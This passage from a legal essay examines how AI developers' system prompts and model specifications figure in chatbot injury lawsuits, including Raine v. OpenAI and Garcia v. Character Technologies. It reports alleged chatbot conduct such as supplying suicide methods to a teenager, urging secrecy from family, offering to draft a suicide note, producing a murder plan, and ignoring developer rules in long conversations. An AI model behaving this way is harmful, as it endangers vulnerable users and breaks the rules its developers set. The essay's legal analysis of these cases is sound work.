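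The developer's position is stronger for a broad model specification. Jurors could not sensibly decide whether one answer departed from a general commitment to balance helpfulness and safety. A flat ban on directions for live wiring is easier to apply, but treating it as the legal plan would reward vague drafting. The company could replace "never give" with "try to avoid giving" and have far fewer defects without making anyone safer. The Michigan Supreme Court raised a similar objection when it refused to let a nursing home's own order set the standard of care.

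Ramakrishnan proposes letting an injured person take a negligence case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness if a model clearly violated legitimate expectations of safe performance. The jury could still find for the developer. Because the test would depend on what people could legitimately expect, a developer would gain little by weakening its own document.

### Garcia and the status of chatbots

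Product liability applies only if the chatbot is a product. The best-known ruling on this is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). A mother sued over the suicide of her son Sewell, who had used Character.AI, an app with chatbots that play characters. The company argued that product liability law does not apply to a service or to "intangible content and ideas" (quoted in George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability*, 2026).

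In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. Some of the mother's allegations concerned what the characters said about sex and suicide. Others concerned design choices: the app did not confirm users' ages, lacked a way to report problems, gave characters human mannerisms, and did not let users exclude indecent content. The judge reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

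This distinction makes a manufacturing defect claim harder. A user who claims that an answer broke the system prompt is complaining about the answer's words rather than a flaw in the app itself, such as a missing filter, and courts have generally refused to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), which Ramakrishnan cites, a federal appeals court refused to hold an encyclopedia's publisher liable for dangerously inaccurate information about mushrooms. Wrong directions for replacing a socket look rather similar to that information. The judge in *Garcia* was considering alleged design defects, so she did not have to decide whether an answer that broke a developer's instructions would be a manufacturing defect.

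Courts have disagreed about whether other software is a product. Ramakrishnan cites *Ameer v. Lyft* (2025), in which a Missouri appeals court held that a ride-hailing app was a product. In 2023 a federal judge in California allowed product liability claims over particular features of social media platforms, while a state judge there held that such platforms were not products but let negligence claims continue. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) cites a 1984 California decision that treated supplying application software on punch cards as a service. That was a tax case about what the customer had paid for, so it is a weak guide to liability for injuries.

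*Garcia* is a trial court ruling made before either side had proved anything. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the judge refused in July 2025 to certify an early appeal. Hurwitz and Lu note reports of a settlement in January 2026 and warn that such settlements may delay the appeal rulings that would clarify the law.

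AI companies still dispute whether product liability law applies to chatbots. OpenAI has argued that ChatGPT is not a product in three suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). In May 2026 Google asked a California court to dismiss a father's suit over his son's suicide, arguing that a chatbot's changing outputs are unsuitable for product liability (Mealey's, 2026, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*).

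### An earlier version as the safer design

A plaintiff who alleges a design defect can treat an older prompt as a safer design that the company has already used, without having to argue that a prompt is the product's plan.

California's jury instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, makes it attractive for plaintiffs to treat the prompt as part of the product's design. Once the plaintiff proves that the design was a substantial factor in the harm, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors consider how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible "at the time of manufacture", how much that design would have cost, and what other disadvantages it would have had. The time of manufacture is debatable for a chatbot that changes every week, but a stricter prompt that was in use two months before the accident was plainly feasible by then.

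Suppose the home-repair company's March prompt told the chatbot to refuse every question about wiring. Customers complained, so in May the company narrowed the prompt to ban only directions for work on live wiring. The accident happened in June. An expert could take the model in use that June and put the injured user's questions to it 1,000 times with each prompt. If the model gave the dangerous steps 30 times with the May prompt and twice with the March prompt, the March prompt would look much safer. The test has to use the June model because the same prompt may work differently with another model.

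The company would answer that the March prompt made the product worse, perhaps by causing it to refuse 40% of harmless questions too, such as which socket to buy for a kitchen. California jurors should weigh that disadvantage, and some would probably consider the May version a sensible compromise. The user might then have a stronger case by proposing a narrow filter that blocks only instructions for work on live circuits. In *Raine*, the parents rely on a real version history, alleging that OpenAI loosened parts of its Model Spec before their son's death.

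This use of old versions could discourage a company from trying a strict rule that it might later relax. The effect is probably smaller for prompts than for cars, because an expert may need months to build and test an alternative axle but can write and test a stricter prompt in an afternoon, even if the company never tried one. The old version mainly adds proof that the company could run its service under the stricter rule, along with records of how customers reacted.

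### Changes made after the injury

Plaintiffs also want to show jurors the stricter prompt that a company wrote after the accident. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 limits this. If a company takes a measure that would have made an earlier injury less likely, the plaintiff cannot use that measure to prove negligence, other blameworthy conduct, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning. The rule's purpose is to avoid discouraging repairs.

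A judge may still admit the change to contradict a witness, such as an engineer who testifies that the old prompt was the safest one possible. The judge may also admit it to prove that the company controlled the system or that a precaution was feasible, but only if the company disputes the point. The home-repair company could therefore keep a later prompt from the jury by conceding that a stricter prompt was feasible. That concession would hurt the company's defense in a design case, where the user has to prove feasibility or the jury has to weigh it.

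The rule protects only changes made after the injury in question. Suppose one user is hurt on 10 June, and on 15 June the company adds a line saying that the ban applies even if a user insists. The first user cannot offer that edit as proof of a defect. But a second user, hurt on 20 June, can offer it to show that the company knew people were getting around the ban, because the edit came before that injury. When a prompt has many users and engineers edit it every week, a change that follows one injury will often precede another. Hurwitz and Lu expect AI's rapid updates to make disputes over such changes "routine rather than exceptional".

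Rule 407 also has a gap that matters to Ramakrishnan's argument about silence: many federal courts apply the rule to a repair but not to the investigation that led to it. The company might keep the 15 June edit out of evidence but fail to exclude the test report that explained why the old prompt did not work. A company worried about lawsuits would then have more reason to make the edit than to write down what it had learned.

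California lets plaintiffs use evidence of later precautions more freely. Its Evidence Code excludes such evidence as proof of negligence or other blameworthy conduct but does not mention product defects. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's Supreme Court held that this exclusion does not apply to strict liability. The plaintiff blamed a crash on an aluminium gearbox, and the jury had learned that the maker later switched to iron. The court thought it unrealistic that a mass producer would refuse to improve a product, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep evidence of the improvement out of one trial.

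That reasoning suits chatbots well because a prompt is easy to edit, and a company that leaves a known danger in place exposes more users to it every day. The reasoning is less persuasive about unnecessary records, since a company can edit a prompt without explaining why.

The difference between the federal and California rules could affect the current suits. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review. Another case, *Lyons v. OpenAI*, is in federal court, where judges generally apply federal evidence rules even to claims under state law. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a judge refused to make *Lyons* wait for a related state case. Both suits include negligence and strict liability claims and concern the same man, who killed his mother and then himself.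 Evidence of a change OpenAI made after the deaths might therefore be admissible to prove strict liability in the state case but not in the federal one.

### Industry standards in strict liability cases

Once the parties are arguing about design, the company may want to tell jurors that its chatbot met an industry standard or that no competitor did better. States disagree about whether the company may do so.

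Hurwitz and Lu (2026) still present *Sullivan v. Werner* as the law in Pennsylvania. That decision treats compliance with standards as evidence about the maker, not the product, so the home-repair company could not defend its design there by showing that its rivals had no ban on advice about live wiring.

A system prompt is part of what the company put into service, so its text is an attribute of the product, unlike compliance with an outside standard. *Sullivan* gives no obvious reason to exclude an older prompt that the user offers as a safer design. Its reasoning would better support excluding the prompt if the user offered it only to show what the company considered careful, because that is evidence about the company's conduct.

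California's more permissive rule comes from *Kim v. Toyota*. A driver lost control of a pickup and argued that it should have had electronic stability control as standard equipment. Toyota could show that its competitors did not make the feature standard on similar trucks, but only as evidence about the alternative design. The home-repair company could likewise use its rivals' practice to show that a stricter chatbot would be hard to run or unpopular, but the fact that no rival had a stricter chatbot would not be enough by itself.

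*Covell v. Bell Sports* (2011) shows how a court following the Third Restatement might reason, but it is no longer a safe guide to Pennsylvania law. A federal appeals court applying Pennsylvania law upheld a verdict for a bicycle-helmet maker after jurors learned that the helmet met the federal standard. The court had predicted that Pennsylvania would adopt the Third Restatement's rules on products. Under those rules, a product that fails to meet an applicable safety statute or regulation is defective as to the risks the law addresses, while compliance is relevant but not a complete defence. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court declined to adopt the Third Restatement in 2014 and later excluded compliance evidence in *Sullivan*.

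### The home-repair chatbot under each theory

The user's best theory depends on why the ban failed. Suppose a server fault dropped the system prompt from this user's conversation but not from anyone else's. That would be close to a conventional manufacturing defect, since this user received something different from what the company meant to supply and from what other customers got. This would be true even if the prompt did not describe every answer the company wanted, because the company had at least planned to include it.

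If the prompt loaded normally and the model ignored it, the other theories look more promising:

| Theory | The user's argument | The main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing defect | The answer departed from the planned output | Every user had the same model and prompt, and the complaint is about information |
| Design defect | The March prompt or a narrow filter would have prevented the answer | The safer version may have blocked too many harmless questions |
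| Warning defect | The screen should have said that wiring advice could be dangerously wrong | The user may have ignored such a warning |
| Negligence | The company tested too little, or launched despite bad results | The user must prove carelessness, and some states restrict use of the ban |

The design theory is probably the strongest of the product claims. It lets the user rely on the prompt to show that the company recognised the danger and could have built a safer service, without arguing that every broken instruction is a defect. It also fits *Garcia* better, provided that the user challenges the missing safeguard and not just the bad advice.

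But product liability may not cover everything the company does to enforce the ban. Ramakrishnan describes a separate monitoring model that watches a developer's other models for misuse but never sends anything back to them. That monitor would be hard to call part of the product the customer received. If the home-repair company's monitor worked this way and missed the dangerous conversation, the user might have to rely on negligence. The same is true if the monitor raised an alert and an employee ignored it, because nothing would be wrong with the monitor's design. Whether a jury could see the company's written rule for responding to alerts would then depend on the state's rules on internal policies. It probably could in Michigan but not in Virginia.

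## How private lawsuits against AI developers have used these documents

The home-repair company's alert rule was sensible, and the harm followed because an employee ignored it. People suing AI developers often attack the rules themselves. They allege that a developer relaxed a good rule, adopted one that was too weak, or had none where it needed one. Each complaint needs different evidence, as the home-repair chatbot shows:

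| Complaint about the rule | Home-repair example | What the document helps to prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company broke it | The prompt bans directions for live wiring, but the model gives them | The company knew of the danger | The company may have taken reasonable care to enforce the ban |
| The company loosened it | The company narrows a ban on all wiring advice, and an accident follows | A stricter rule was feasible | The old rule may have done harm of its own |
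| It was too lax | The prompt allows such directions for anyone who claims to be an electrician | Staff considered the danger and accepted it | The user needs other evidence of what a careful company would do |
| It was missing | The prompt does not mention wiring | Very little | The user must prove that the company should have foreseen the danger |

### The rule changes in Raine v. OpenAI

*Raine v. OpenAI* includes all four complaints but is mainly about a loosened rule. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August and amended their claims in October. The *First Amended Complaint*, by their lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that Adam came to treat the chatbot as his closest confidant, and that it gave him information about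 suicide methods, urged him to keep his thoughts from his family, and offered to draft a suicide note.

The parents claim design defects, inadequate warnings and negligence, among other things, but not a manufacturing defect. Their lawyers write that ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed." Because they are challenging the design itself, they don't have to show that any answer departed from it. They rely on three documents to describe how the design changed, but in each case the text supports only part of what they allege.

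The earliest document is a set of behaviour guidelines from July 2022, which called for a refusal such as "I can't answer that" when someone requested self-harm content. The parents read this as a ban on any discussion of suicide. The passage they reproduce is narrower, covering only requests for inappropriate content and defining self-harm content as material that promotes, encourages or depicts acts of self-harm. A request for methods probably falls within that definition, but a teenager who writes that life feels meaningless is not obviously requesting such material.

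The parents also say that OpenAI "programmed" ChatGPT to refuse. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) describes a less direct process, in which human reviewers used the company's guidelines to rate sample answers and the model generalised from their ratings. A rule taught this way makes refusals more likely but cannot guarantee them.

On 8 May 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o, the model that Adam used, OpenAI published the first draft of its Model Spec. The parents allege that the draft replaced refusal with an order to keep talking. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) did say that the assistant should give people with mental health problems space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support, and "not change or quit the conversation". But it also had a rule that the assistant "must not encourage or enable self-harm", with a request for suicide methods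 as an example of what to refuse. Users and businesses could override the draft's defaults, including the instruction to stay in the conversation, but not its rules. The self-harm rule therefore ranked above that instruction, contrary to the parents' claim that engagement was "the primary directive".

The timing is a more serious problem for the parents. OpenAI wrote in the draft that it had not yet used the document in its current form, although parts came from earlier training material. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* likewise describes researchers and trainers using the document as a plan. So the text published on 8 May might not have shaped the model launched on 13 May. The line about not quitting the conversation could have come from the earlier material, or it could have reached the model months later. The parents will need OpenAI's training records to find out which.

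The last change came on 12 February 2025, two months before Adam's death. The parents allege that OpenAI took self-harm off its list of disallowed content and moved it to a section that merely urged caution. OpenAI did move it but kept the ban. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) repeats the 2024 ban word for word under the heading "Do not encourage self-harm" in its section on risky situations, with another example of a refusal. The ban applies at the platform level, which outranks instructions from businesses and users. The guidance on mental health conversations applies at the user level, but it became firmer, because the assistant should now "never" change or quit the conversation.

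The amended complaint acknowledges the surviving ban and calls it ineffective. *News Alert* (2025), a summary of the complaint from the parents' side, says that OpenAI had downgraded the ban to an instruction to take care, which the published text contradicts.

In another allegation, the parents seem to confuse two versions. They blame the rushed launch in 2024 for contradictory rules, including one against asking users what they intend. That rule appears in the 2025 version, in a passage about illicit requests. The 2024 draft encourages clarifying questions when a request is unclear.

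The documents therefore support a narrower claim than the one in the complaint. By 2025 OpenAI clearly wanted its models to keep talking to people who disclosed suicidal feelings, and the 2022 passage contained no instruction to do so. But OpenAI never withdrew its written ban on helping those people harm themselves.

That ban gives the parents a simpler argument, which is that the chatbot broke OpenAI's own rule if it explained suicide methods to Adam. But a broken rule suggests a technical failure, which is how OpenAI has described the problem, and the parents' lawyers call that explanation a distraction. By focusing on the edits, they can blame decisions that people made. The chatbot's offer to draft a note can support both arguments, because it fits the instruction to stay engaged and also breaks the ban on enabling self-harm.

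### From an edit to an intention

The original complaint alleged that OpenAI had rushed GPT-4o to market without enough testing. According to the *News Alert*, the amendments change the theory "from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct." The amended complaint lists seven claims, none of which is a separate intentional wrong, so the change probably matters most for punitive damages. California allows those for conscious disregard of other people's safety as well as for intended harm, so the parents don't have to prove that OpenAI meant to hurt anyone.

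People at OpenAI wrote and approved the new wording, so the edits were deliberate. That does not show that they expected the change to endanger users or made it to keep users talking longer. The parents allege "on information and belief" that OpenAI's internal data showed a sharp rise in mental health crises after May 2024. Lawyers use that phrase for facts they expect to prove but do not know first-hand.

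The specifications suggest a more innocent motive. Both versions include an example of a bad reply to a suicidal user, in which the assistant says it is uncomfortable and changes the subject. The drafters may have thought a flat refusal would leave a person in crisis feeling rejected. They may also have known that longer conversations were good for business. Drafts, messages and test results would be much better evidence of their reasons than the published wording.

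The parents also rely on what happened after the February edit. According to the *News Alert*, Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to 300 in April, and the share containing self-harm language rose from 1.6% to 17%. One would expect these increases if the edit had made the chatbot harder to leave, but also if Adam was becoming more distressed, regardless of what the specification said. The figures would be stronger evidence of the edit's effect if OpenAI had retrained his model on the new text shortly before the rise.

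As evidence of a safer design, the 2022 guideline has the advantage that OpenAI had used it for almost two years, so it was feasible. Its drawback is that a specification, unlike a system prompt, works through training, so an expert would have to retrain GPT-4o under each rule to compare the two properly. Putting the old rule in a system prompt would be an easier approximation, but OpenAI could fairly say that it tests something different.

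Another alternative may suit the parents better. Edelson PC cites a September 2025 open letter in which clinicians recommended that ChatGPT respond to any expression of suicidal thoughts by saying it is not human and directing the person to a crisis line. This response avoids the coldness of "I can't answer that" without inviting a long conversation.

The parents also argue that OpenAI could have blocked conversations about suicide in the same way that ChatGPT refuses requests for copyrighted song lyrics. Those refusals are decent evidence that blocking was possible. They are weaker evidence that OpenAI gave the two problems different priority, because its written rules called for refusing both lyrics and suicide methods. Comparing how well OpenAI enforced each rule would be more useful, but the complaint gives only examples of enforcement.

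### Testing before launch

The complaint also treats OpenAI's safety framework as a rule that the company broke. The parents allege that Altman moved GPT-4o's launch to the day before a Google event, that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. They attribute the one-week figure to press reports. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) repeats these allegations on behalf of another user, which is not further evidence that they are true.

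The framework may not have been meant to prevent this kind of harm. The parents themselves describe OpenAI's preparedness team as evaluating catastrophic risks. In the Massachusetts train case that Winters describes, the court would not presume that a speed limit was meant to protect motorists. OpenAI could similarly argue that its framework was meant to prevent disasters rather than a suicide. The rushed testing could still help show how the company weighed safety against speed.

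The most useful figures in the complaint come from OpenAI's own later tests. In August 2025 the company published a system card, or testing report, for its newer model, GPT-5. Edelson PC reports that GPT-4o had scored 100% on refusing self-harm instructions in tests with a single question, but 73.5% in conversations with several turns. The parents infer that OpenAI had relied almost entirely on single-question tests before launching GPT-4o. By their own account, the system card only suggests this, and the company's test records could prove them wrong.

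On 26 August 2025, the day the parents sued, OpenAI also wrote that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". The parents can use this admission about the product's performance as an opponent's own statement. However, OpenAI did not say when it learned of the problem. The parents have strong evidence of notice if OpenAI knew before April 2025, but if it found out that summer, they must argue that it should have looked for the problem sooner.

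Ramakrishnan's worry about silence applies here. OpenAI ran a more realistic test and published the result, and within months the figure appeared in a lawsuit against the company. If OpenAI had never run the test, the parents would have had to pay an expert to run it, and they might not have had access to the old model.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI answered the complaint on 25 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes the company as saying the death "was not caused by ChatGPT." OpenAI wrote that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about having recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. He had also told it that he had repeatedly reached out to people in his life, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine*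 (2025).

OpenAI's answer to the lawsuit also relies on documents. The news report *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* describes OpenAI's arguments that Adam misused the chatbot and that GPT-4o had passed thorough mental health testing before its release. OpenAI also cites its published safety scorecard and invokes Section 230, a federal law that shields online services from liability for content that other people provide.

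The test records are the kind of evidence that helped OpenAI in *Walters*, where the plaintiff had no evidence to counter them. But the Raines can cite the 73.5% figure. If the scorecard measured only single questions, it would be weak evidence of how safe the model was for someone who sent hundreds of messages a day. OpenAI would need to show that it had considered long conversations before launch, or that few developers at the time knew to test them.

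Both sides can also use the 100 referrals. They are evidence that the chatbot often did what the specification required, which makes it harder to call the rules a sham. But each referral also suggests that the system had detected a possible danger. The parents can ask why the chatbot responded to the hundredth warning sign the same way it responded to the first, and why no written rule called for a stronger response.

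OpenAI's terms of use support the argument that Adam used the product in ways the company had forbidden. But a developer that forbids a use has usually foreseen it, and a ban is a weak precaution when the user is a teenager in crisis.

Neither side's selection from the chats is a safe basis for judging the case. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI called the extracts in the original complaint selective and said it had given the court the transcripts under seal. It added in December that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

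### Rules that allowed too much

In August 2025, Reuters revealed that Meta's internal standards for chatbots allowed romantic or sensual conversations with children. Unlike a company accused of breaking or loosening a good rule, Meta could not point to the rule it had written in its defense. The document, *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, ran to more than 200 pages and set out which answers staff should treat as acceptable. According to Reuters, Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved it. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine but called the passages about children erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

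A lax rule is powerful evidence in one respect, because an answer that the rules allowed looks like the company's choice. When a chatbot breaks a strict rule, the company can blame the technology. Meta's explanation that the passages were a mistake leaves open how they got past so many reviewers. Its better argument is that the standards marked the outer limit of what a reviewer should accept, rather than the ideal answer. A company may tolerate an answer in that sense without wanting its chatbot to give it.

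A private plaintiff would still have to connect the standards to an injury. An example in the standards causes no harm unless a chatbot follows it, so the plaintiff would need a conversation of the kind the passage permitted, held while the passage was in force. Justice Boehm's reasoning in *Wright* applies in both directions, so the company's rule also could not lower the care it owed, however sincerely its staff believed such conversations were acceptable. In Virginia, jurors might never see the document.

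Families have sued OpenAI over its decision not to tell the police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter, in suits concerning a reporting threshold that was allegedly too high. In February 2026 the shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account the previous June over violent content. Staff had discussed telling the police, but the company decided that the account did not meet its test of a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others.

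If OpenAI applied its test correctly, it broke no rule of its own, and the families must show that the test was unreasonable. The obvious part to challenge is the word "imminent." Someone who plans an attack for months may never seem about to carry it out, so a threshold that requires imminence will miss many cases in which police would have time to act. Under a much lower threshold, though, OpenAI would send police the private conversations of many people who were writing fiction or venting anger. A jury could reasonably prefer a threshold between the two, but it would have little industry practice to guide it.

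The families may find it harder to establish a duty. American courts do not usually require a business to protect strangers from a customer's crimes. California made an exception in *Tarasoff* (1976) for psychotherapists whose patients threaten an identifiable person, and a court applying California law would have to decide whether a chatbot company is comparable to a therapist. The families could also argue that OpenAI took on a duty when it began reviewing dangerous accounts. But nobody in the town knew about the reviews, so nobody there could have relied on them, and banning the account did not obviously make the shooter more dangerous.

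After the shooting, OpenAI told Canadian officials that it had changed its criteria and would have referred the account to the police under the new ones. This is close to an admission that a lower threshold was workable, but it is not an admission of negligence. In an American federal court, Rule 407 would normally stop the families from using the change to prove negligence.

In September 2026 OpenAI asked a Florida federal court to dismiss one of the suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The first argument is much weaker when, as in Tumbler Ridge, employees have read the conversations and debated whether to call the police. An escalation rule creates that kind of knowledge, since its purpose is to send dangerous conversations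 to a person for review.

### Missing rules and the suits of autumn 2026

Some of the newer suits depend less on any particular document. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports thirteen complaints filed on 13 and 14 October, eight of them by state attorneys general. Four of the five private suits add to the growing number in San Francisco, and the fifth is a proposed class action about children's data.

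One lawsuit concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide. According to a press release from his family's lawyers, Tech Justice Law (2026), ChatGPT began discussing philosophy with him unprompted and, over several months, persuaded him that living meant suffering and that death would free him. The family alleges that the safeguards were insufficient and that the product was unsuitable for developing minds.

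If that account is accurate, the written rules at issue in *Raine* may not have helped him much. A ban on enabling self-harm works best when someone mentions self-harm, and a model could discuss the meaning of suffering for weeks without clearly breaking it. The family's real complaint is that OpenAI had no adequate rule for such conversations with a child, or that it let children use the product at all. To prove this, they will need experts on adolescents and evidence of earlier incidents, because a document that omits a danger cannot show that the company knew about it.

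Another suit that autumn concerns a victim who was not the user. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes allegations that the chatbot fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then produced a personalised plan for killing him. The complaint criticises OpenAI's safeguards and alleges that the company put engagement before safety. A broken rule may be easier to argue here, because the February 2025 Model Spec says the assistant should refuse to help anyone who reveals an illicit purpose, and hardly any case could be clearer than a murder plan. The husband never relied on that rule, but the railway cases did not require a motorist to have read the rulebook.

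### Why system prompts rarely appear in complaints

The complaint in *Raine* relies on OpenAI's specifications, which the parents' lawyers could download. Plaintiffs have to write a complaint before discovery begins, so they will usually draw on what the developer has published or what employees have leaked. Most system prompts have been neither published nor leaked. A developer that publishes its rules therefore makes it easier for plaintiffs to bring detailed allegations, while a more secretive rival may face only a general allegation that its safeguards were poor. Discovery should reduce that difference later, if the case against the rival reaches that stage.

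An incident involving Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, shows how a plaintiff could use a prompt as evidence. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X. xAI then announced that it had tested Grok's instructions and traced the behaviour to specific lines, including one that told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. The home-repair user's expert would run nearly the same experiment, but here the developer ran it and published the result. If the posts had led to a physical injury, the victim would have had unusually good evidence that the prompt was dangerous and that deleting a few lines would have made it safer.

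The posts are a poor basis for a negligence claim, since offence is not an injury to body or property. A prompt would be much more useful in a case like *Raine*, where the plaintiffs' lawyers may yet obtain the instructions that OpenAI placed before Adam's conversations. Those instructions would be easier to connect to his death than the Model Spec, because the model received them directly in every conversation.

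### What the courts have decided

No court has yet decided how much weight a model specification, system prompt or safety framework carries as evidence of the standard of care in a chatbot injury case. The rulings so far are mostly about where and when the cases will proceed.

*Raine* is one of twelve cases that San Francisco Superior Court coordinated in February 2026. The court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists it alongside suits from San Diego, Alameda and Los Angeles counties. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that Judge Stephen Murphy paused all twelve until a trial judge took over. OpenAI wrote in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more cases.

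Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reported from a July hearing that the number of suits could soon grow from about two dozen to 50 or more, and that the litigation could take years. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) reported that the families were still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

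Two other rulings in these cases had little to do with the documents. Daily Journal reports that the federal judge let *Lyons* go ahead because of "substantial doubt" that the related state case would resolve all its issues. In April 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account, which it had already suspended, blocked until a further hearing in May (Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)). The order shows that a court will act quickly on an immediate danger, but it is temporary and does not decide whether OpenAI had been careless.

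Some plaintiffs also rely on statutes. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises the motion to coordinate, which described eight of the suits. Four of them included negligence per se claims. If a judge accepts that a statute sets the standard, those plaintiffs will need the Model Spec much less, and it could then serve mainly as evidence of what OpenAI knew. If the judge rejects those claims, the jury will have to decide what a careful developer would have done, and OpenAI's own rules will be among the few detailed guides in evidence.

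## Whether jurors treat a company's rule as the legal standard

Jurors in a case like *Raine* could use OpenAI's rules as evidence of what the company knew without accepting them as the measure of reasonable care. Judges who exclude company rules, or warn jurors about them, doubt that jurors can separate the two uses. Anecdotes from real trials support both views. A potential juror in *Wal-Mart v. Wright* readily equated breaking the rules in an employer's handbook with falling below what the employer thought reasonable, but the jurors in the Florida playground case saw the school's rules and still found no negligence.

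The best-known experiments on closely related questions concern a carmaker that calculated whether a safety improvement was worth its cost and decided against it.

### The car-defect experiments

Viscusi's *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000) tries to explain verdicts such as *Jimenez v. Chrysler*. A six-year-old boy died when the rear door of his family's minivan opened in a crash. Chrysler had considered a better latch, which would have cost $100,000 for tooling and 50 cents a vehicle, but decided the risk was too small to justify it. The jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages. Viscusi points out that jurors in such a case may weigh 50 cents against one child's death, rather than the cost of changing every vehicle against the number of deaths the change would prevent.

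A verdict like this cannot show how much the calculation mattered, because the jury also heard about the death and the allegedly defective latch. Viscusi therefore described the same accident to different groups of people and varied what the company had done beforehand.

*Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) describes two experiments. In the first, 489 people eligible for jury service read about a car with a dangerous electrical system. The maker could have prevented ten expected deaths by changing the design for $40 million, or $400 a car, but it kept the old one. Participants learned that courts had already awarded $800,000 in compensation and that the company had since fixed the design. After reading standard jury instructions on punitive damages, they decided whether to award any, and how much. The second experiment added two versions of the story and 206 people.

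| What the company did before the accident | Share awarding punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No cost-benefit analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing each life at $800,000 | Unchanged | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing each life at $3 million | No lower | $10 million |
| A staff engineer's analysis, which the company did not use | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis, with an account of the good that similar studies had done | 76% | $1 million |

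The third row is the most surprising. This company followed an official method, using the federal road safety regulator's figure at the time of $3 million per life. That was almost four times the value used by the company in the second row, yet the median award against it was nearly three times as large. Viscusi suggests that jurors treated the company's figure as an anchor, a number that pulls later estimates towards it. In his explanation, jurors wanted the company to value safety more than it did, so a higher figure led to a higher award.

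The effect on whether jurors punished the company at all is less clear. Viscusi wrote in the working paper's abstract that risk analysis made punitive awards more frequent, but the 2015 account reports no such increase for the analysis that valued lives at $800,000. Because 85% of people already punished the company that had done no analysis, the rate had little room to rise. Also, only about 100 people read each version in the second experiment, so the difference between 85% and 89% could easily be due to chance.

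The drop from 89% to 76% within the second experiment is harder to dismiss. In the 76% version, the company explained that similar studies had led it to strengthen doors and add stability controls, and that it had chosen other changes that might save more lives for less money. This somewhat supports the view that good records protect a careful developer if jurors see the whole record and not only the decision that went wrong. But three quarters of the participants still wanted to punish the company.

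### Why mock jurors punished the company

Viscusi thinks these results show that jurors judged badly, since in his view they should not punish a company for weighing costs against risks. The results have at least two other explanations.

First, the companies differed in what they knew. The one that did no analysis thought there might be some risk, but not a significant one. A company that put a dollar value on the expected deaths knew that people would probably die, which gave jurors a legal reason to punish it more harshly. Most courts would also let jurors use a company's safety rule as evidence of what the company knew, so a harsher verdict would not prove that jurors had mistaken the rule for the legal standard. But knowledge cannot explain the whole pattern, because the companies that valued a life at $800,000 and at $3 million knew the same things.

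The second explanation is that the jurors disagreed with the company about how much safety was worth. MacCoun's comment published alongside the article, *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, accepts the results for the sake of argument but suggests that they may reflect a clash between risk analysis and ordinary ideas of justice and blame. In 2015 Viscusi himself put the value of a statistical life in the economics literature of the time at about $7 million. The new electrical system would have cost $4 million per life saved, so by that measure the jurors who thought the company should have installed it were right about the design, although a mistaken valuation is not necessarily reckless.

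Feigenson (2003), in *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, raises a similar objection to another of Viscusi's experiments. In the experiment's story, an airline declined to repair a cargo door for $2,000 when the expected loss (the chance of an accident multiplied by the damage) was $1,500. Under a test that Judge Learned Hand proposed in a case after *The T.J. Hooper*, a company is not negligent for skipping a precaution that costs more than the loss it is expected to prevent. Yet 84% of participants across four versions of the story awarded punitive damages. Feigenson suggests that jurors may reasonably expect a company to take a precaution unless its cost is out of proportion to the risk, and $2,000 is not much more than $1,500. About 30% of the judges who read the same stories also awarded punitive damages, and the share rose to 69% when 290 people had died.

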